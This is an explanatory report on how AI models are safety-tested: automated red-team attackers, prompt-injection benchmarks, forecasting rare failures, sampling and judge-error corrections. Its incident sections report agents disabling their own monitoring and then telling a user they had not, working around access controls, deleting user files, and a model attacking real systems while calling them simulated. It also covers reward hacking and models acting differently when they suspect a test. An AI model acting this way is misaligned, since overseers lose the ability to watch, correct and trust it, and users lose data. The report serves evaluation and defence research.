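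A technique counts as covered after one success, so technique coverage can't distinguish an attack that works every time from one that worked once. It also can't reveal techniques missing from the list. In AutoPI, the benchmark sets the attacker's goal and the location of the attack, so even full coverage of the 34 techniques wouldn't reveal failures that depend on a different goal or setting.

### Successful attacks as training data

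Developers often train the next model on the attacks that broke the last one, so a narrow set of attacks can lead to narrow protection. Training on those attacks also makes them less useful as tests, so Wallace and colleagues held back some of GPT-Red's attacks. They measured each attack's average success rate over repeated trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset in each high-level domain and the entire agentic coding domain.

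After training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Training on less reliable attacks can therefore give substantial protection against more reliable ones. This is encouraging for frontier targeting because it suggests that a developer could defend against some reliable attacks without having found them. However, both halves came from the same attacker and probably share many techniques. In the tests with lower results, a large share of the attacks also still worked, so a developer would still need to look for the reliable ones directly.

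GPT-5.6 also did well against new attacks. When GPT-Red attacked it in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of the attempts worked. It also resisted every attack in the competition's human-written dataset (a manual check corrected one grading mistake). But the human attackers wrote their attacks for earlier models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red had helped to train GPT-5.6. The Go experiments suggest a newly trained attacker would be a harder test.

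Attacks found on one model can help protect others. Yun and colleagues collected prompts by attacking a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then used them to train nine larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. The trained models' defence rates ranged from 97.5% to 99.4%, compared with 56% to 99.7% when the training prompts came from the best earlier method. The advantage came mostly from models that the earlier prompts had protected poorly.

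Narrow training can make some failures more common. Damianakis and Psounis cite a 2026 study in which developers added attacks built around two templates to a model's training. Attacks from a family the model hadn't seen then succeeded 30.7% of the time instead of 25.7%. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training early versions to recognise instructions injected into tool outputs made them more likely to follow instructions hidden in text a user had pasted. Retesting only the attacks used in training would not have revealed either problem.

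Damianakis and Psounis have not yet trained a defender on AutoPI's attacks. Their results show that a broad search produces a wider range of attacks, but whether that range makes a model safer still needs a direct test with equal amounts of training data.

### When the attacker is weaker than the target

An automated tester may find no failures because the target is robust or because the attacker is too weak. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, examined this problem with more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would act as attackers, and ran four existing attack methods. They counted a harmful behaviour as elicited if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

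They measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. To compare an attacker with a target, they converted each score x to log(x / (1 − x)) and subtracted the target's value from the attacker's. Their median curve across targets is:

attack success rate = σ(1.73 × gap − 0.79)

According to the curve, an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest in the study, would elicit 31% of behaviours from a target with the same score, 14% from a target that scores 75%, and 5% from one that scores 85%. Success falls steeply once the target is more capable than the attacker, but it never reaches zero.

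The effect on a trained attacker could be even larger. If that 5% comes from 25 attempts that are each equally likely to succeed, a single attempt works about 0.2% of the time. Only about 3% of groups of 16 attempts would then contain a success, so the attacker would have little to learn from. This is one reason to start with weaker targets, where more groups contain both successes and failures, and move to stronger ones later, as *Climbing the Hill* does.

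Panfilov and colleagues warn that their curve may not apply to a weak model trained specifically to attack. The AutoPI comparison suggests they are right. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* has only four billion parameters, yet it broke 87.4% of scenarios against a target with 35 billion. Parameter count is only a rough guide to capability, and prompt injection may be easier than the attacks in the earlier study. Still, a small attacker can do well against a larger model after suitable training, much as weak Go players learned to beat KataGo. But the same attacker broke only 5 of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5.

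The target's safety training also matters. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their general capability predicted, while most later models followed the trend. Testers can therefore use capability as a warning that an attacker may be too weak, but they can't use it to determine how many failures remain.

A weak judge is less of a problem during the search. When Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same and changed the judge that guided it, the share of behaviours elicited by at least one of the 25 prompts hardly changed. A better judge mainly helped to pick the most effective prompt. A tester who used a weak judge may therefore already have a working attack in the logs, and can find it by rescoring all the saved responses with a better judge.

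### Which gaps come from difficulty and which from rewarding success

Difficulty targeting is the clearest cause of the hard-side blind spot, since a reward for success would give full credit to attacks that always work. However, an attacker rewarded for success may miss other reliable attacks because it keeps rewriting the first one it finds. Under either reward, a weak attacker can also miss reliable attacks if it never produces a first success to learn from.

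Attackers repeat a few techniques mainly because they are rewarded for success. This happened with a frozen defender in Tava's experiment, and AutoPI covered fewer techniques when it refined a successful approach than when it tried everything on its list. The OpenSIR experiment showed that rewarding a fixed difficulty instead wouldn't solve this, since neither reward depends on variety. Coverage improved with additions to the reward or the search, such as a list of techniques, several different defenders, or repairs that stopped old attacks from working. None of these additions guarantees that the attacker will find a kind of failure outside the scenarios and scoring rules it started with.

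Both approaches neglect requests that rarely break the target. A request that breaks it once in a thousand tries gets an average reward of 0.001 when the reward is for success, and practically nothing when the reward peaks at a success rate of one half. If the rare failure occurs in a group of 16, that prompt gets a large advantage, but repeating it will almost never work.

These experiments also provide little evidence about how common such failures are. Tava's defender answered each attack once, at temperature zero, which hides most random variation. Regular checks with 56 harmless prompts measured only whether training had made it refuse too often.

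## Failures seen in deployment and in rare-event studies

Models sometimes fail in ordinary use on requests far from the frontier. The attacker experiments barely covered ordinary use, so the evidence comes from tests with many easy questions, replays of real conversations, forecasts from small samples and reports of incidents. In several cases, the cause looks more like a situation nobody had thought to test than a random lapse.

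### Errors on tasks that people find easy

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for a level of difficulty at which language models never fail. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks, with each question asked in 15 natural wordings. They ranked the questions by difficulty, mostly using simple measures such as the number of letters in an anagram, and used a survey to convert these measures into the percentage of people expected to fail.

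The models did worse as difficulty rose, but they also failed some easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. Only GPT-4 on science questions was almost perfect from the lowest difficulty up to medium. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails at "Add 3913 and 92", then gets it right when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

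These errors may be consistent weaknesses rather than occasional lapses. "Easy" here means easy for people. A scale fitted to the models' own responses would rate a short anagram as hard if most models failed it, and an adaptive test using that scale could then easily find the weakness. The percentages also average over many questions, so a model that fails 10% of an easy group may fail each question one time in ten or always fail the same tenth of them.

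The study is also dated, and it left out models that use tools or extended reasoning. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar errors from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problem persisted in later models, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show how common it was.

### Failure rates in real conversations

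For more recent models, the best evidence comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate how often a new model will misbehave before anyone uses it:

1. They sample conversations at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and cut each one off after a user message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response.
3. A grading model checks each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools.
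4. After the release, they run the same checks on real traffic and compare the rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. One behaviour, "calculator hacking", is a form of reward hacking, which means earning credit in training without doing the task as intended. It appeared in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, or about one in 2,800. A test of 1,000 random conversations would have only about a 30% chance of including a case, and a 95% chance would require about 8,500 conversations. Even rare grading mistakes can distort estimates of rates this low.

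The study also compares replayed random conversations with a deliberately difficult set, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts". These are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, so they lie near or beyond those models' frontier. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the random conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13, about what chance would give.

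This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether difficult prompts reveal changes in everyday failures. If one ability governed both, a model that improved on the difficult prompts should usually have improved in ordinary use too. But thirteen cases are few, and OpenAI didn't select the prompts for a pass rate of exactly one half.

Predicting the rate itself was harder. The next table shows how often the replay gave a closer estimate for GPT-5.4 than two alternatives.

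| Change in the real rate | Closer than Challenging Prompts | Closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 4 of 4 categories | 8 of 11 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All categories | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

Replaying conversations is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. If little has changed, the old model's rate is at least as good a guide. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which the replay put at 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between their replay setup and the real product. They calculate that with a perfect setup, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

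The sample also excludes business customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. Before the GPT-5.4 release, the researchers set their expected detection threshold for a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. Misbehaviour rarer than that could still occur up to 30 times a day in a product with a million daily conversations.

Outside researchers rarely have access to such traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) propose using public conversation datasets instead. Williams and colleagues tried one of these, WildChat, and found that predictions made from it were weaker but still informative.

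### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A failure rate of 35 in 100,000 could come from a few requests that nearly always cause the failure or from a tiny risk on every request. Repeating the same requests is the only way to tell which. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of failure for each request and use it to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

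Let q be the chance that a response to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour, which is 1 − p if the behaviour counts as a failure. Jones and colleagues convert q to a score:

score = −log(−log q)

The score rises with q. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a score falls linearly as the score rises above some level. The method measures q for a random sample of queries, fits a line to the ten highest scores, and extends it to estimate the highest q in a much larger set.

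Suppose the highest q among 1,000 queries is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. For simplicity, draw the line through just those two points. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then shrinks −log q by a third:

| Number of queries | Predicted highest q |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who got one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. But the worst of a million queries would produce the behaviour about once in 15 tries.

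Measuring a q of one in a million by repeated sampling would take millions of responses. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoid this by calculating the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other wording that would give the same information.

The researchers tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, then checked the forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 others. The typical forecast of the highest q was off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were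 too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

Many of the values were tiny, so a 50-fold error could be small in absolute terms, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. In a smaller experiment, the researchers did measure q by repetition, counting any response that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and they were right about whether the highest q would pass 50% in three cases out of four.

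In another experiment, which involved no attacker, a language model wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs in areas such as sales and medicine. The target then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was power-seeking or self-preserving. When no prompt in the sample had made that option more likely than not, forecasts of its highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, a modest improvement over the simpler method's 0.18. A model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

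If a model were equally likely to fail on every query, the highest failure probability, q, would stay the same however many queries the tester added. In these experiments it grew, so some queries were much riskier than others. But small risks also add up, even when no single query stands out. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, at least one failure is almost certain.

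These forecasts assume that the sample comes from the same distribution as real queries and is large enough to reach the part of the tail where the straight line begins. Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to an unusual group that breaks the model 90% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one, and the ten highest scores among the rest would not reveal the risk. The first assumption also fails when attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets at most 1,000 times larger than the sample, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

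Testers can't make this kind of forecast from a set of frontier items. The forecast depends on how common each level of risk is, and a generator that saves only items with pass rates between 40% and 60% discards that information. Testers therefore need a separate random sample of realistic queries, however good the frontier test is.

### When agents misread routine instructions

OpenAI publishes reports on AI agents that ignored instructions or took actions nobody had authorised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 of these incidents by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. OpenAI learned of three of the four newest incidents only months after they happened. In one, an agent worked around access controls to download data from a government website. The automated grader for the task did not consistently treat this as a problem.

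ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents from early October that began with routine coding work. In the first, someone had told an agent not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history. The agent later took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. In the second, an agent moving a program removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then told the user that it had not. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet, and that the agents may have just been too persistent in completing their tasks. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

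The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that the model deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own reports.

These cases show that serious failures can happen without an attacker. A bank of harmful requests would probably not have included an instruction to stop sending chat messages, because the instruction looks harmless.

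The reports describe nineteen incidents but don't give the total number of runs, so they don't show how often such failures happen. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue of agents acting against their users' intentions, omits this total too. It lists 44 cases, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. These are also only the cases that someone noticed. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that manual audits and outside researchers had uncovered the agent breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic, while automated detection had found none of them.

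A report also cannot show whether the same agent would fail again. To find out, someone has to recreate the situation and run it many times, as Anthropic did after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. That is about 4 in 100,000, which looks like a very rare lapse. But in a recreation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Both figures can be right, because the situation was rare and the model often failed in it. (A later search turned up a fourth incident among transcripts that the first had missed.)

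Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, failed about 30% of the time in the recreation. That is fairly close to their frontier, so a generator that selects borderline items would probably have kept this scenario. Anthropic did not foresee the incidents from its pre-release tests, and it says it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The tests therefore covered too narrow a range of scenarios, and changing the difficulty alone would not have fixed that.

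It is not known whether frontier tests would have caught OpenAI's October cases. OpenAI says it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. Running those tests on the models from October, with many repeats of each scenario, would help show whether the agents had lapsed or had a stable weakness.

### People and languages the tests leave out

Every benchmark covers the harms, kinds of attack and settings that its developers chose. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses the term *threat-model coverage gap* for the difference between the people those developers had in mind and the people who use the system. Automated attackers often beat human red teamers on benchmarks, but the developers have already fixed what counts as a success. An attacker can therefore search the chosen cases faster without revealing which cases are missing.

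Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More measurements on the original group would not have revealed the error.

Gaikwad looked for a similar gap in language models by giving 75 harmful requests from HarmBench to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both in English and in machine translations into five other languages.

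| Language | Unsafe responses, of 75 |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Tagalog | 5 |
| Hindi | 7 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Swahili | 8 |
| Bengali | 8 |

The overall rate outside English was 35 in 375, or 9.3%. Gaikwad's statistical test counts these as 375 separate requests, although they are the same 75 in five versions. The difference also appears in a stricter test that compares each language with English request by request. The probability of such a one-sided result by chance is about 3% for Tagalog and 0.4% for Swahili and Bengali.

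The scoring is a bigger concern. A small classifier labelled the responses, and no native speakers checked them. If it wrongly flags one safe response in ten in these languages, those errors could account for the whole difference. Gaikwad acknowledges this and presents the experiment as evidence that a gap exists, but not as a measurement of its size or cause.

If the difference is real, it shows how a difficulty scale can mislead. All 75 requests look easy for this model in English, so an adaptive test would move on to harder ones, even though some of the 75 are not easy in Swahili. Once testers think to add Swahili, automated methods can search it thoroughly, but someone still has to suggest the local slang, political references and indirect expressions that a translation loses.

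Gaikwad accepts that user reports help fill the gap after release, but incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so failures in other languages are less likely to enter the records developers use to decide what to test next. Gaikwad also notes that a 2023 study bypassed GPT-4's safeguards with translated requests 79% of the time, though the models and methods are too different for a direct comparison.

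### Models that suspect a test

All these estimates rest on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. This has become harder to defend because, as Williams and colleagues point out, models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and then behave differently. OpenAI writes that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be cautious, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 units. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that suspicion alone had the same effect and that every item had a discrimination of 1. A model that passed an item half the time in testing would then pass it about 16% of the time in use, and one that failed an easy item 1% of the time in testing would fail it about 5% of the time in use. The tester would have measured the frontier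 of a more cautious model than the one in use, and everything beyond that frontier would be harder in practice than it looked. The instruction to be cautious probably caused much of the rise in that experiment, so the true effect of suspicion could be far smaller. It could also be hard to notice, because person-fit statistics rarely detect a model that is cautious throughout.

Suspecting that an environment is simulated can also make a model look less safe. In Anthropic's recreations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so some of their failures might not occur on real systems. This is less reassuring for Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing the real internet as a simulation during the original incident. In reruns with stronger signs that the environment was real, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence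 was unmistakable.

More realistic tests make models less likely to reason about being evaluated. Williams and colleagues found that models did so about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and much more often in traditional evaluations. Frontier items may be especially easy to recognise as tests, since their generators often add role-play and elaborate arguments to plain requests, but the study didn't test them separately. A tester could check by mixing frontier items with replayed conversations and comparing how often the model mentions being tested in each.

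## Dividing a test budget between the frontier and everything else

Suppose 99% of the requests a model receives are easy, and it fails 0.1% of them. The other 1% lie at its frontier, and it fails half of those. A million requests would then produce about 990 failures on easy requests and 5,000 at the frontier, for an overall failure rate of 0.599%. A tester who can run only 10,000 tests has to decide how many to run on each group.

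### The standard rule for splitting tests

The usual way to divide a test budget is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. It assigns tests to each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). For a pass-or-fail result with failure rate f, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)).

| Group | Share of use | Failure rate | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Share of tests |
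|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.0313 | 86% |
| Frontier | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 14% |

The rule gives the frontier a share of the test budget 14 times its share of use, but most of the budget still goes to easy requests because they are so much more common.

The rule is hard to apply because it requires the failure rates the tester is trying to measure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) starts with a pilot of ten tests per group, then adds half a pass and half a failure to each group's results. Without that adjustment, ten passes would give an estimated standard deviation of zero, and the group would get no further tests. Here, the pilot would almost certainly find no failures in the easy group, and the adjusted rule would send about 98% of the remaining tests there. That is too many, but it only raises the standard error from 6.1% of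 the true failure rate to 7.9%, whereas abandoning the easy group would miss one failure in six.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tested a version of the rule on four capability benchmarks. They grouped questions by how much a smaller model's answers varied and saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget compared with random sampling. They achieved this with only a mild preference for uncertain questions. Their formula adds a constant to every group's estimated standard deviation, so no question is more than about 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as another.

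### How the question changes the split

If a frontier failure does ten times as much harm as an easy one, the tester should multiply the frontier's standard deviation by ten, which reduces the easy group's share of tests from 86% to about 38%. A tester who only wants to rank models should run almost all tests at the frontier, because an easy test provides about 1/250 as much information about ability as a frontier test.

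The next table compares five ways to split 10,000 tests. The ability column assumes a discrimination of 1 and correctly recorded difficulties. The last column gives the chance of seeing, at least once, a type of failure that affects 1 in 10,000 easy requests.

| Easy tests | Frontier tests | Standard error of failure rate, relative to true rate | Standard error of total harm, relative to true harm | Standard error of ability | Chance of seeing the rare failure |
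|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | no valid estimate | no valid estimate | 0.020 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 16.5% | 2.2% | 0.021 | 10% |
| 3,850 | 6,150 | 8.5% | 1.6% | 0.025 | 32% |
| 8,620 | 1,380 | 6.1% | 2.7% | 0.053 | 58% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 9.9% | 9.8% | 0.17 | 63% |

Moving the first 1,000 tests from the frontier to easy requests barely affects the ability estimate and makes the other estimates possible. There is therefore little reason to run every test at the frontier, even when the main purpose is ranking.

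Searching for failures calls for yet another approach. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) points out that the quickest way to find a failure is to keep testing the situation where failure is most likely, but that may turn up the same failure every time. In the example, 10,000 frontier tests would produce about 5,000 failures, and 10,000 easy tests would produce about ten. If the 5,000 all came from four tactics and the ten had ten different causes, the easy tests would have revealed more kinds of failure.

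Neyman allocation also handles reliable attacks poorly. The outcomes of an attack that always works have a standard deviation of zero, so once the tester knows this, the rule assigns the attack no more tests. Ordinary traffic also doesn't show how often attackers will use it, since they can switch to whatever works.

Deciding whether to accept a model update is a separate problem. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), the tester gathers evidence step by step. Neyman allocation can slow this down by rarely testing the prompts that most limit how fast evidence can build up.

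### Correcting for an uneven sample

Testing some requests more often than they occur in use doesn't have to bias the estimate. The tester can weight each result by the group's share of use divided by its share of tests:

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of all failed tests / number of tests

Suppose the tester splits 10,000 tests evenly between easy and frontier tests and sees 5 easy failures and 2,500 frontier failures. The raw failure rate is about 25%. The weights are 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for easy tests and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for frontier tests. The corrected estimate is therefore (5 × 1.98 + 2,500 × 0.02)/10,000, or 0.599%.

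*Active Testing* (2021) shows that the same correction works when the program chooses each test based on earlier results. The program must choose at random and record the probabilities it used at the time. It must also give every kind of request on which the model might fail a nonzero chance of being chosen (the positivity condition).

If a generator never produces easy requests, weighting can't correct its estimate of the overall failure rate, because there are no easy results to weight. Its estimate here would be 0.5%. If the failure rate on easy requests rose tenfold to 1%, the true overall rate would rise to 1.49%, but the estimate wouldn't change.

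Generators that write new text pose a further problem, because nobody knows how often users would send a particular generated prompt, so the tester can't calculate its weight. Sorting generated prompts into easy and frontier groups doesn't solve this, because the prompts in each group may differ from what users send. It is safer to sort real requests into groups and draw at random within each one. The sorting doesn't have to be accurate. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased for any grouping, as long as every group gets at least one test.

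Pinterest uses this kind of sampling to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant. The constant keeps low-risk items in the sample, and the system reweights the results afterwards.

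If easy tests have only a tiny chance of being selected, the estimate of the overall failure rate is unreliable. With 100 easy tests in 10,000, each easy failure has a weight of 99. About 90% of the time, the tester would see no easy failures and estimate an overall rate near 0.5%. The rest of the time, a single easy failure would push the estimate to about 1.5%. The estimates would average out to the true rate, although no individual tester would get it.

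Worse, the usual checks may not reveal the problem. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a system with two separate regions of failure. Suppose the system draws a number from a standard normal distribution and fails if it is above 4 or below −3. A tester who knows only about the first region might draw numbers centred on 4, so that half the tests fail. After reweighting, the estimate would settle at about 1 in 31,600, with a small reported error. The true rate is about 1 in 720, or 44 times higher. The tester would almost never discover this, because each test has only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of drawing a number below −3.

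Drawing a fixed share of tests from the natural distribution limits the weight any one result can have. If that share is 10%, the maximum weight is 10.

### Evidence from cars and simulated robots

Engineers have used these methods for years to test self-driving cars, which crash too rarely for random testing to be practical. In 2018, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues estimated the chance of an accident on a simulated highway 2 to 20 times faster than with random simulation (*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*).

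In work from the same year, Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. They trained a program on earlier, weaker versions of each agent to predict failures, then concentrated tests where it predicted them. Finding a failure in the typical agent took 198 times fewer attempts for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000.

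When Uesato and colleagues used random testing to compare 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed, so the results gave no way to rank those 36. Rerunning situations that had caused failures in training often found failures quickly, but in one case it found none, even though the agent still failed in other situations. The predictor can also miss failures, since it depends on weaker versions failing in ways related to how the final one fails. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the targeted ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

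In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), most simulated traffic behaves normally, but at critical moments one nearby car may make a dangerous move. Even then, the program picks that car's move from normal behaviour a fixed share of the time. The method needed about 500 times fewer tests than normal traffic did for one driving system and 6,000 times fewer for another. The second system crashed in 4.6% of the adversarial tests, nearly 300,000 times its rate in normal traffic. After reweighting, the rates for all five types of crash matched those from normal traffic to within the test's precision. Picking from normal behaviour 10%, 30% or 50% of the time worked well, and the best share differed between the two systems.

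More recent work tests complete driving systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two targeted methods found failures in a commercial trucking system where random testing had found none.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a reweighted crash-rate test with a separate test of specific driving skills. The skills test leaves out "trivial" cases, in which the car has to do little or nothing. But the paper also cites a study in which over 90% of self-driving crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That finding is a good reason not to rely on the skills test alone, although ordinary conditions are not the same as trivial cases.

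*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports results for Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills tests. In about 3,500 simulated laps, its estimated crash rate was 3 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a fault that nobody had written a test for. When another car edged into a roundabout at a particular relative position, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

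Cars are easier to test this way than chatbots, because engineers can record normal traffic and calculate how likely each manoeuvre is.

### Rare responses to a fixed request

The probabilities are easier to calculate when the tester fixes the request and studies only the range of responses, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) draw responses from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then reweight them to match the original model's probabilities. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling. Mixing some of the original model's behaviour into the altered version ensures the positivity condition holds.

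They also asked five small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When each model gave its single most probable response, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B on 0.3%. With 10,000 random responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests and Olmo to 18%. Some of these failures may be judging errors.

Reweighting can in principle produce much larger gains. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report an average efficiency gain of more than 800-fold for events rarer than one in ten million. They used small models and events with known probabilities, such as the appearance of particular words, so the gain for harmful behaviour could be quite different.

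A precise estimate of how often one wording of a prompt produces harmful responses may be a poor guide to the rate for another wording. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

### How large a random sample to keep

If a failure affects a share q of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random tests is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/q tests, or about 30,000 for a failure that affects 1 in 10,000 requests. The table shows what a tester gets by setting aside part of a 10,000-test budget for random requests.

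| Random tests | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 failure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 (10%) | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 (30%) | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 (100%) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Giving random tests 10% of the budget is a reasonable starting point. They would probably reveal a 1-in-1,000 failure while leaving most of the budget for other tests, but finding no failures wouldn't rule one out. After 1,000 random tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests.

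Repeating the random sample helps if the failure persists across rounds. Thirty rounds of 1,000 tests give a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure at least once. Estimating its rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes far more tests, about a million, because it requires about 100 sightings.

### When most flags are false alarms

These calculations assume a perfect judge. Suppose 10,000 easy tests contain ten real failures, and the judge catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. It will produce about 100 false flags, so only about 8% of its flags will be real, and the measured failure rate will be 1.09% instead of the true 0.1%. If 500 of 1,000 frontier tests produced real failures, the same judge would raise only about five false flags.

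Even a much better judge's flags are unreliable when failures are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of items break the rules, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false.

Testers can correct the measured rate with a formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, given in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (share of real failures caught − false alarm rate)

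In the example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), which gives the correct 0.1%. But the answer depends on a small difference between two larger numbers, so if the tester believed the false alarm rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would more than double, to 0.21%. Nearly one time in five, the judge would by chance flag fewer than 100 responses, and the formula would give a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to compare scientific reviews, sets the estimate to zero in such cases, but in a safety test that zero would be dangerously reassuring.

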